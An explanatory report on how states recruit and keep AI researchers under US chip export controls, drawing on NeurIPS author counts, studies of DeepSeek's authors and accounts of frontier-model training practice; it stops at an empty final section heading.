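# State programs to recruit and retain AI researchers under technology exclusion

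## Technology exclusion, latent capability and the place of researchers

State programs to recruit and retain AI researchers are the means by which governments attract people who can build artificial intelligence, keep them at home and sometimes hinder rivals from hiring them. A *talent program* is a government scheme that pays, funds or privileges selected researchers to work in the country. Such schemes often court *returnees*, researchers who studied or worked abroad and then moved back to their *country of origin*. (Studies of AI talent commonly take this to be the country of a researcher's first degree, which stands in for nationality.)

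Countries with free access to AI technology run these programs for ordinary economic reasons. A country without that access may be unable to buy the best chips, the machines that make them or the models that run on them, so it also needs people who know how to build AI to keep open the possibility of doing so until circumstances change. How well this can work depends first on what the country lacks.

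### Degrees of exclusion

*Technology exclusion* is the refusal, by law or agreement, to let a state obtain certain goods, software, knowledge or training. In AI, the most important refusals are US restrictions on *compute*, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, run and experiment with models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has expanded its controls in steps since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes their purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for *frontier models*, those among the most capable at a given time.

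Iran and North Korea face the strictest exclusion, a full embargo under which the United States forbids nearly all exports, including AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists both among the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, along with China, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Treatment within this group differs greatly, because the licensing route that BIS opened for some advanced chips in January 2026 covers only China and Macau. A seller in a third country who wants to re-export the same chips to Iran faces a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS will normally refuse.

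China is denied the best chips and tools, but a good deal of trade continues just below that level. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out the conditions, which are heavy. A chip must stay below limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and the processing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

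US-approved AI chips have been slow to reach China. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to congressional figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also restricting supply. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August under case-by-case import licences, but each had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Approvals are therefore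 a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers have, and part of the shortage is China's own choice as it builds up a domestic chip industry.

That industry has grown quickly but is still weak in frontier training. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, while Nvidia's still dominated frontier training. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied performance per chip by the number of chips produced and concluded that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up because export controls constrain its most important ways of scaling. Much of that constraint is on chip-making equipment, which determines how many good chips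 a country can make for itself.

A company that cannot import chips may still rent them in someone else's data centre, but US rules now restrict this too. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued on 31 May confirmed that firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate. A rule of 19 November extended the controls to data centres owned by others, because cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced American chips from countries that may not receive them (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence for any advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre giving such firms more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power. About 570 chips just under the January rule's ceiling for China would reach that figure, a tiny fraction of the number that Tencent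 alone had approval to import.

The Gulf states get better chips than China does, but under certain conditions. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a newer generation than the H200, if they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the United States eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose government and certain companies may now receive AI chips and servers without a licence, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The companies include G42 and its affiliate Core42, as well as American firms operating there, including Amazon and xAI, as Freifeld reported for Reuters.

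Everyone else in the UAE still has to apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that the approval of two Emirati AI companies lapses after 270 days, in April 2027, unless they "become US companies" or BIS decides otherwise. The rule does not define the phrase. Conditional access is also spreading beyond the Gulf in a simpler form. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

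Most of Europe can buy the chips it wants for its own use, but European developers rely heavily on American chips, and a decision in Washington could change the terms of sale. In January 2025, for example, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

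Europe also supplies technology that others depend on. The Dutch company ASML, with the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf as key suppliers, makes equipment that chip manufacturers need. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend American controls on such equipment to European companies. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have since backed the Dutch, and the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). In this dispute, the Europeans are under pressure to help exclude China but are not excluded themselves.

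Models are a separate matter from chips. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters its developer has published for anyone to download, and a user in Tehran who has the hardware can run one without an export licence. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule removed the export-control category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for models whose developers keep the parameters secret. But downloading a finished model does not give a state the ability to make the next one, and governments try to retain researchers to preserve that ability.

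### Latent capability and hedging

*Latent capability* is the ability of a state to build a technology it has not yet built, within a known time of deciding to do so. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where a country with enrichment plants and trained physicists may be months or years away from a bomb it has not chosen to make. *Hedging* means deliberately keeping such a capability so that the decision to build stays open. In *Never Say Never Again*, an article from the early 2000s, Levite asked why the 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had not come true, and offered nuclear hedging as an explanation for the behavior of many states.

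For AI, the counterpart would be the time a state needs to train a frontier model after deciding to. A rough way to think about it is to suppose that the state gathers everything it lacks at once and then trains:

time to a frontier model ≈ the longest wait for any missing input + the time to train

Suppose a state needs 18 months to obtain chips, two years to assemble a competent team from nothing, and four months to train a frontier model. If it seeks the chips and builds the team at the same time, it is 28 months from having the model. If it already has the team, it is 22 months away, because it must still wait for the chips. Now suppose a change in US policy cuts that wait to three months. The state with a team is then seven months away, while the state without one is still 28 months away. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that it is worth keeping researchers a country cannot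 yet fully employ when the other missing inputs might arrive faster than new people can learn the work.

The formula makes hedging look better than it is because it treats the waits as independent. AI researchers learn by running experiments, which require compute. A team that spends years without chips may no longer be competent to train a frontier model, even if its members are still employed, so a government that hedges with researchers has to find them enough hardware to stay in practice.

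The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. A bomb either works or doesn't, and a design that worked in 1945 would work today. But a model is at the frontier only relative to others of its time, so a state that needs two years to match today's best model will by then have matched a two-year-old model. Its latent capability shrinks whenever the leaders speed up, even if nothing changes at home. A nuclear program also usually involves a political decision that historians can look for, whereas AI developers train models continually for commercial reasons.

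This makes hedging hard to recognise. A grant that brings a machine-learning professor home looks the same whether the ministry behind it wants a strategic option, better universities or more start-ups. Researchers who study nuclear history face a similar problem. In a later chapter on states that turned back from nuclear weapons, Levite (2019) stressed that such research depends on good primary data and called for care in interpreting it. For AI talent programs, it is safer to describe what a program does for a country's capability, and to call hedging a motive only where there is evidence of what officials intended.

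### What goes into a frontier model

A state needs six things to train a frontier model: compute, data, algorithms, energy, money and people. Export controls mainly target compute. Data is the text, code, images and records of completed tasks that a model learns from. Algorithms are the model's design, the training procedure and the many smaller techniques that make training efficient. Energy means a reliable supply of electricity on the scale of heavy industry; the first data centre of the planned US-Emirati cluster in Abu Dhabi is to draw one gigawatt, out of five for the whole site. Money can buy most of the other inputs where sellers are willing and the law allows it. People combine the other five to build the model.

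AI researchers propose changes to a model's design, data or training method and run experiments to find out which ones help. Engineers build and maintain the software and hardware that let thousands of chips work on one training run without failing. Many people do both kinds of work.

Some of what AI researchers know is in published papers and code. Some is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that documents do not fully convey and that people learn by doing and pass on by working together. An engineer who has seen large training runs go wrong may recognise the early signs of trouble in a new one without being able to write down a rule. If much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, a state has to hire someone who has it or let its own people acquire it slowly.

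### Three questions about people

Researchers are hard to control, but this does not by itself show that a state with good researchers can escape technology exclusion. That inference conflates three questions that have different answers and require different evidence.

**Can one state deny people to another?** A government can keep foreign students from learning in its laboratories by refusing them visas. It can also control what they learn after they arrive. US law, for example, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. The researcher's own government may also impose *exit controls*, which are rules or practices that forbid travel abroad or require permission for it. All of these measures restrict movement or access but don't remove what a person already knows, so they work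 best early in a career or before a researcher has joined the project that matters.

Nobody can train a frontier model without hardware, so the useful question is how large a shortage of compute skilled people can make up for. Evidence from China bears only on that question, because Chinese developers have domestic chips and some imported ones, and before November 2026 they could rent compute abroad under looser rules. If a Chinese laboratory equals an American one with a fraction of the hardware, skill has made up for the shortage, but that would be weak evidence about a team in Pyongyang that has almost no hardware. The UAE is the reverse case. Its favoured companies can import the best chips without a licence, but they may lack enough people who know how to use them.

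**Are people harder to deny than the other inputs?** This question is comparative, so a "yes" can mislead in either direction. Governments might be fairly good at denying people and even better at denying chips, in which case people would be harder to deny than chips but still not very hard to deny. Or researchers might move freely while chips stayed strictly out of reach. People would then be by far the hardest input to deny, but the state that recruited them would have no chips for training models.

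A government deciding whether to hedge needs all three answers and a guess about how soon the inputs it lacks might become available. Recent experience suggests that access can open quickly. BIS still presumed denial for an H200 bound for China at the start of January 2026, but not by the end of that month. G42 still needed a licence for the chips it used in Abu Dhabi in early July, but no longer needed one by the end of July.

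## Where leading AI researchers train and work

More of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, and almost all of those in China took their first degree there. Three years earlier, the United States was well ahead. Two analysts followed a group of Chinese researchers at American laboratories for six years and found that most stayed. The change seems to have come mainly from newer researchers, because China trains far more of them than before and keeps a larger share.

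### Counting authors at one conference

Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), an annual machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of submitted papers. Its list of authors is a rough register of people who publish well-regarded research. Analysts can look up where each author studied and now works to see which countries train these researchers and which employ them.

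MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, first tracked where leading AI researchers train and work using data from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers NeurIPS 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang took over the series at Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers NeurIPS 2025.

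That conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced about 40% of the authors from first degree to current employer. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese report on Ma's Washington Post article, gives the exact number as 10,280. The career histories came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own details. AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

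The table compares the new results with those of the two earlier editions. The 2019 figures are from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and include doctoral students at the institutions where they were studying.

| NeurIPS conference | Took first degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US | Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China |
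|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

The last column is China's *retention rate*, the share of researchers originating in a country who work there. In 2025 the rate was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. A country with a high rate still keeps few researchers if few start out there. The United States employed 34% of the 2025 authors, but only 13% took their first degree there, so it attracted most of its researchers from elsewhere.

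MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian-educated researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad and that one-fifth of those in the 2022 sample were working in India. But the Carnegie Endowment found that India's share of the leading researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution made its ranking of the top 30. Peking University ranked first, a position Google had held in 2022.

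The number of leading researchers working in the United States may have risen even as the country's share fell. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same pace, the number working in the United States rose by about 60%, while the number working in China more than tripled.

Ma and Yang also give a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures appear to compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, regardless of when they moved, rather than count moves made in 2025. About 3,520 of the traced authors work in the United States and about 1,340 took a first degree there, a difference of 2,180, which matches the published gain to within rounding. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,690.

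### How much of China's group comes from elsewhere

China has spent two years trying to recruit foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The published shares allow an estimate of how many leading AI researchers in China started out in another country. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the share working in China as 40.6%.

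- Took a first degree in China: 57% of 10,280 ≈ 5,860
- Of those, work in China: 69% of 5,860 ≈ 4,040
- All who work in China: 40.6% of 10,280 ≈ 4,170
- Work in China but took a first degree elsewhere: 4,170 − 4,040 ≈ 130

That is about 3% of the researchers working in China. The estimate is sensitive to rounding because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The published 57% could be anything from 56.5% to 57.5%, and the 69% anything from 68.5% to 69.5%, so the number of researchers from elsewhere could be between about 60 and 200, or 1.5% to 5% of China's group. If the net loss of 1,729 was calculated by the subtraction described above, there are about 5,900 Chinese-origin researchers, and the range narrows to between 2% and 3%.

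A separate count supports this. The Economist analysed the 2025 conference for *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports some of the results. Half of the researchers began their careers in China, nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees remained there, and about 37% of all the researchers were based in China. So of every 100 researchers, about 35 began in China and stayed, which leaves about two of the 37 based there who came from elsewhere. The earlier editions show that China's research community was just as home-grown when it was much smaller. In 2022, 57% of the 46% who began in China stayed, which is 26% of all the researchers, and 27% worked in China.

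These figures don't measure how well China brings its own people back. Many returnees took a first degree in China and a doctorate abroad, and the calculation counts them among the 4,040, together with people who never left. The retention rate also combines the two groups. A program that persuaded 500 such returnees to come home from California would raise China's retention rate but leave the number of researchers from elsewhere at 130.

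The 130 include Chinese citizens who went to college abroad and now work in China, because the analysts classify researchers by the country of their first degree rather than by citizenship. For the same reason, the 130 exclude any foreigners who went to college in China and stayed. The first group is probably larger than the second, so the number of foreign nationals among leading AI researchers in China is likely to be even smaller than the calculation suggests.

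### What the ratio of 30 to 1 compares

The most quoted figure from the 2025 study is the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States to US-origin researchers working in China, which was 30 to 1. The Carnegie Endowment gives this definition with the 2022 figure, which was 46 to 1.

Newspapers turned this into a statement about returning, from which a reader would conclude that almost nobody goes back. The Straits Times' summary was that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, one in China had made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further and reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America, only one had moved from the United States to China.

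Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Pittsburgh and now runs a laboratory in Beijing has moved from the United States to China. This person appears on neither side of the ratio, because it counts only researchers working outside their country of origin. Even if ten thousand such people returned tomorrow, the right-hand side would not change. The ratio would fall only because fewer Chinese researchers remained in America.

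Another major reason the ratio is so large is that China educates over four times as many of these researchers as the United States does. After adjusting for this, a Chinese-educated researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated one is to work in China. That is still a large imbalance, and it fits the finding that few people from elsewhere work in China.

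Ma and Yang also found that, among researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Chinese-origin researchers nevertheless became less likely to work there. IANS wrote that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased, which could suggest the opposite. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Adding four points gives 42% for 2025, or about 1,480 people in the sample. They make up about a quarter of all Chinese-origin researchers, compared with over a third in 2022 by the same calculation.

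China is better able than before to keep the researchers it trains, and a smaller share of them now work in the United States. Chinese-trained researchers still make up a larger share of the US research community than they used to, because China trains many more of them. By this estimate, they also outnumber American-educated researchers at US institutions, who are about 35% of the total.

### Researchers who were already in the United States

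To find out who had moved, which a count at a single time cannot show, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 authors in the NeurIPS 2019 sample. Exactly 100 of them had taken a first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. The six years between the two observations included the pandemic, when travel between the US and China nearly stopped, and a series of US prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang note that about 90% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates had historically stayed long term. The 87% in AI is close to that, although other studies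 have found a sharp rise in departures across the sciences.

The sample is only a hundred people. If it were drawn at random from all such researchers, the true share who moved to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even 18% would be far from a mass return. Of the ten who returned, two founded companies and two took leading positions at large technology firms, so their number may be a poor measure of their importance. The sample also excludes anyone who reached the United States after 2019, including those whose decisions recent visa rules would have affected most.

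### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025, credits nearly everyone who worked on a model as an author. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses these lists to reconstruct the company's workforce. It traces the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers through OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions authors give on their publications. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever listed Chinese institutions, and 49 had listed an American one at some point. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

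Johnston and Zegart extended the work to seven papers and 356 authors in an update for the Hoover Institution (2026). They found affiliations for 271 people, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2% the year before. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have stayed in China throughout. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore exaggerates in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China".

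The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had been abroad ended up in China, which Johnston and Zegart treat as a problem of American retention. The figure does not measure how often Chinese researchers return, because the authors were chosen for having worked with a Chinese company. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers study in the United States, and that 900 stay and 100 go home. If DeepSeek hires 10 of those who went home and gets help on a paper from two who stayed, a study of the company's authors would find that 10 out of 12, or 83%, had returned, even though the actual return rate was 10%.

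The OpenAlex records have weaknesses. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston and the drug companies Pfizer and Otsuka. Some AI researchers do work on medicine, but in several of these cases OpenAlex has more likely merged different people who share a common Chinese name. Such errors would give some authors a foreign career they never had, so the true share who never left China would be higher than 53.5%. They could also inflate the citation counts of the authors with American ties, whom both studies describe as the most accomplished. However, OpenAlex would miss a master's degree in London that led to no publication, and such omissions would inflate the recorded share who never left.

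Some of the listed authors are also not researchers. For the paper on its V2 model, DeepSeek listed 105 people under research and engineering, 31 under data annotation and 18 under business and compliance. Staff who label data or handle contracts have less reason to study abroad than people with doctorates, so counting them may make the technical team look more domestic than it is. Even with these limitations, the data support a modest but important finding that a company can build models close to the frontier when a large part of its staff, perhaps more than half, has never trained or worked outside China.

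### Why the findings agree

The three sets of results are compatible. The growth of the field explains how China could overtake the United States as a place of work even though only a tenth of the Chinese researchers in America went back. The finding that 70% of DeepSeek's authors with experience abroad are in China reflects how those authors were selected, as the example above shows.

In 2019, about 16 of every 100 NeurIPS authors had a Chinese first degree and were at an American institution, while 11 worked in China. If a tenth of the 16 later moved to China, they would add one or two people to the 11. By 2025 the conference accepted four times as many papers. If the number of authors grew in proportion, there were about 400 authors in 2025 for every 100 in 2019, and about 165 of the 400 worked in China. Returns from the 2019 group would account for about 1% of the increase from 11 to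 165.

The remaining 99% must have been outside that group. Some went to the United States later and came home soon after finishing a degree, and the available figures do not separate them from those who never left. The Economist's count, as reported by City AM, suggests that many never left, since around three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees also continued their studies in China. More than half of DeepSeek's authors have the same background.

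Ma and Yang of the Carnegie Endowment suggest that jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules both encouraged researchers to stay. Their data show only where researchers ended up, not how much each factor contributed. Whichever mattered more, the practical implication for a state facing technology exclusion is similar. China educated most of its leading AI researchers itself, and another government can do little to draw them away except offer them something better.

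### What a conference count can miss

The new sample is much larger than the old ones, so chance affects its results far less. The margin of error for a share of 41% falls from nearly four percentage points with 675 people to less than one with 10,280. But MacroPolo drew a random sample in 2022, whereas the 2025 figures cover the authors whose full careers Ma and Yang could trace. If people who keep complete profiles on OpenReview differ from those who don't, a larger sample will not correct for the difference.

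Such a difference could change the headline result without being very large. If, among the 60% of authors outside the sample, 35% worked in China and 40% in the United States, the two countries would be about level, with between 37% and 38% each. Nobody has shown that the missing authors are distributed this way, but The Economist also estimated China's share at about 37%, four points below the Carnegie figure. It estimated that about half began in China, compared with Carnegie's 57%. The differences between the two counts are a better guide to the uncertainty than the margin of error.

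The baseline is uncertain too. For the 2022 conference, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% of authors at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones, compared with 46% and 27% in the Carnegie comparison. By Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, the American share has since fallen by eight points rather than 12. China's rise is about the same size in both, and every count shows a rise. I would put more weight on that than on the seven-point lead.

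NeurIPS is also only one conference. Teams that submit fewer papers there will look smaller than they are, and some kinds of AI work hardly appear at all. AI World looked at the affiliations on every paper accepted in 2025 and likewise found that Chinese and American institutions had a substantial share, with Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. This gives some support to the findings about researchers who publish at NeurIPS, but it doesn't cover researchers who don't publish there.

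A broader study, Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), used online professional profiles to track 1.6 million people in technical AI jobs, from software developers to researchers. The United States and India had the most, but the data did not cover the workforce inside China, so the ranking omits one of the main contenders. In 2025, Indian-trained people made up 19.0% of the AI workforce in the United States, up from 15.6% a year earlier, and 33.4% in the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese-trained share was falling in several large destinations, even though it has risen among NeurIPS authors in America. Countries can therefore draw their ordinary AI workers and their leading researchers from different places. A Gulf state, for example, may find plenty of people in India to run data centres and adapt existing models but still struggle to hire anyone who could design a new one.

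Interface also uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin, and justifies this by noting that only 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) study outside their own country. This makes the method reasonable for large groups but less reliable for small ones, such as US-origin researchers in China. The Carnegie sample probably includes only about 50 of them, and a few dozen Chinese citizens with American first degrees could make up most of that number.

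The data may also not yet reflect recent changes in American visas and research funding, as IANS notes, because a person who published at NeurIPS in 2025 may have chosen a graduate school in 2018. If those changes are keeping Chinese students away, the effect will appear in data from the next few conferences.

Author counts miss unpublished work, which is their most serious gap for judging who could train a frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep much of their best research secret, and someone who spends three years making their training runs more efficient may publish nothing. Chinese developers have released more of their models openly, often with detailed papers, so a count of authors probably makes the United States look weaker than it is. Secrecy could also explain part of Google's fall from first place in the ranking, since a company that publishes less will drop even if none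 of its researchers leave.

The few figures for people inside the closed American companies vary widely. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list on which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. About 42% of NeurIPS authors in the United States have a first degree from a Chinese university. OpenAI's contributors may include many people who are not researchers, and Meta's list was short, so neither figure represents the industry. But they do show that the people who build a particular frontier model can be quite a different group from those who publish at a conference.

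## What know-how moves when a researcher moves

Someone who helped train a frontier model knows things about it that the published paper and the model's parameters don't reveal. They may remember which promising ideas failed and why the team chose one data mixture over another.

Some of this know-how is tacit knowledge in the strict sense. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper about sharing knowledge inside organisations, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People usually need such knowledge even to follow written instructions, according to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). The rest is facts that people could write down but don't, because they lack time or their employer wants to keep the facts secret. A new colleague can learn in an afternoon that an experiment failed, but may need years to learn how to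 design a good one.

### One training project, stage by stage

A company that trains a language model from scratch usually begins with ablations, experiments in which researchers change one thing at a time in a small model. Successful results are often published. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, an account of an open model, reports that a memory-saving form of attention (the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another) did as well as the standard form. The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text. Any rival can adopt the result without repeating the test.

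Failed experiments are much harder to find in print. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to training such models, warns that published reports "only show what worked". In a lecture on the same subject, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

Knowing which changes have failed can save a lot of compute. Suppose a team wants to test 20 changes, each test uses 1% of the compute for the final training run, and 15 of the changes turn out to be useless. The tests will use 20% of the compute for a full run. A recruit who has already seen those 15 changes fail elsewhere could cut this to 5%. In practice the saving would be smaller, because a change that fails in one model may work in another. The saving matters more to a developer who is short of chips than to one who has plenty.

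Next the team collects and cleans its data. Papers often describe the sources and proportions but give less detail about the mistakes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports them more openly than most. Early in training, the Mellum2 team saw two sudden jumps in the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and traced them to passages with hardly any variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. The team's software had also sorted the data so that duplicates fell at about the same place in each of 16 portions, which made the loss dip 16 times in every phase of training. Removing the duplicates would have been difficult, so the team left them in. An engineer who has been through this would probably suspect duplicates as soon as regular dips appeared.

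The team must also get its chips to work together. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and the data among many chips, which constantly exchange results. The principles are public. Hugging Face has published a free manual of nearly 100 pages that draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. But frontier developers use thousands of chips and often their own software, and some faults don't stop the run. Tunstall mentions a bug in the code that split calculations between chips, which spoiled a run for days before anyone noticed. Three such days on 10,000 chips would waste 720,000 chip-hours.

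During the main training run, engineers watch for loss spikes, sudden jumps that can ruin a model if they don't subside. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, gives a rule for detecting them. In simplified form, it is:

spike score = (current loss − recent median loss) / recent variability

The median covers the latest 1% of the training run, and a score above 5 counts as a spike. Anyone can copy this rule, but an engineer still has to decide what to do after a spike. A common response is a rollback, in which the engineer returns to an earlier saved copy of the model and continues from there.

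DeepSeek's training spikes kept coming back after rollbacks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two techniques that solved the problem. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses a routing network to send each token to a few of many specialised parts. DeepSeek stopped updating the routing network in step with the rest of the model. This slowed training by about 20% while in use, but DeepSeek used it only when needed, so the overall slowdown was negligible. DeepSeek also kept certain values inside the network within fixed limits, for example between −10 and 10. Other developers can now use both techniques, but they still have to judge whether a particular spike will pass by itself, and a wrong guess either way wastes compute.

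Good monitoring helps with that judgement. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in an entire run and attributes this to fixes guided by continuous logging of signals from the model's experts and from the procedure that adjusts its parameters. An engineer who leaves the company can remember which signals were useful, but the new employer will have to build its own logging system.

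After the main training run, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. Outsiders can also do this if the model is open-weight. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Huawei chips. The run completed all 800 steps without a failure, but at the stated settings it processed at most 840 million tokens, while the main training of a language model takes trillions. The experiment is good evidence that a team can adapt an open model on Chinese hardware, but weak evidence that it could have trained the original.

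Finally, a researcher brings experience in deciding what to change in the next model. Papers help with this decision only indirectly, because they report on questions a team has already chosen. A researcher who has worked on several models from the first ablation to release has had many chances to learn which small-scale results hold at full size. This experience is likely to stay useful longer than any single fact about a past run.

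### Learning by hiring

Economists call it "learning by hiring" when a firm gains knowledge by recruiting people from firms that already have it. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that engineers carry tacit knowledge between companies. How much knowledge they transfer depends on the circumstances of the move, the organisation where they learned and the resources of their new employer. The same engineer may therefore be very useful to one employer and much less useful to another.

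Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI. They used 213 terms to identify AI jobs by title and description in a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They then mapped moves between 23,596 publicly listed firms from 2010 to 2022, with separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. A firm scored highly in the network if it hired from other high-scoring firms.

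AI hiring became more concentrated. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers received 73.0% of those who moved in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. But in an average year, only 72.6% of the most central American firms in the AI network kept their place, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers.

Firms that rose in the network also became more valuable. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly the market value of its shares plus its net debt) the following year, after adjusting for assets and staff numbers. Having more AI employees was not associated with a higher value after the same adjustment. Li and colleagues also compared firms whose rank had jumped with similar firms whose rank had not. The firms that jumped were worth about 10% more in the years afterward, with a margin of error from under 1% to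 about 21%.

These results are consistent with good hires bringing valuable knowledge with them, but don't show that they did. Li and colleagues did not measure knowledge transfer directly, and they point out that a firm with good prospects attracts both experienced staff and investors. The evidence that the firms earned higher profits was also weak.

The sample is also a poor match for frontier AI. It includes people who worked with robotics and automation products, and JPMorgan Chase and Walmart were among the ten most central American firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, and the study left out China and all moves between the three regions it covered. Its findings are better evidence about the general market for AI workers than about the effects of a senior researcher's move from California to Beijing.

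### Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu

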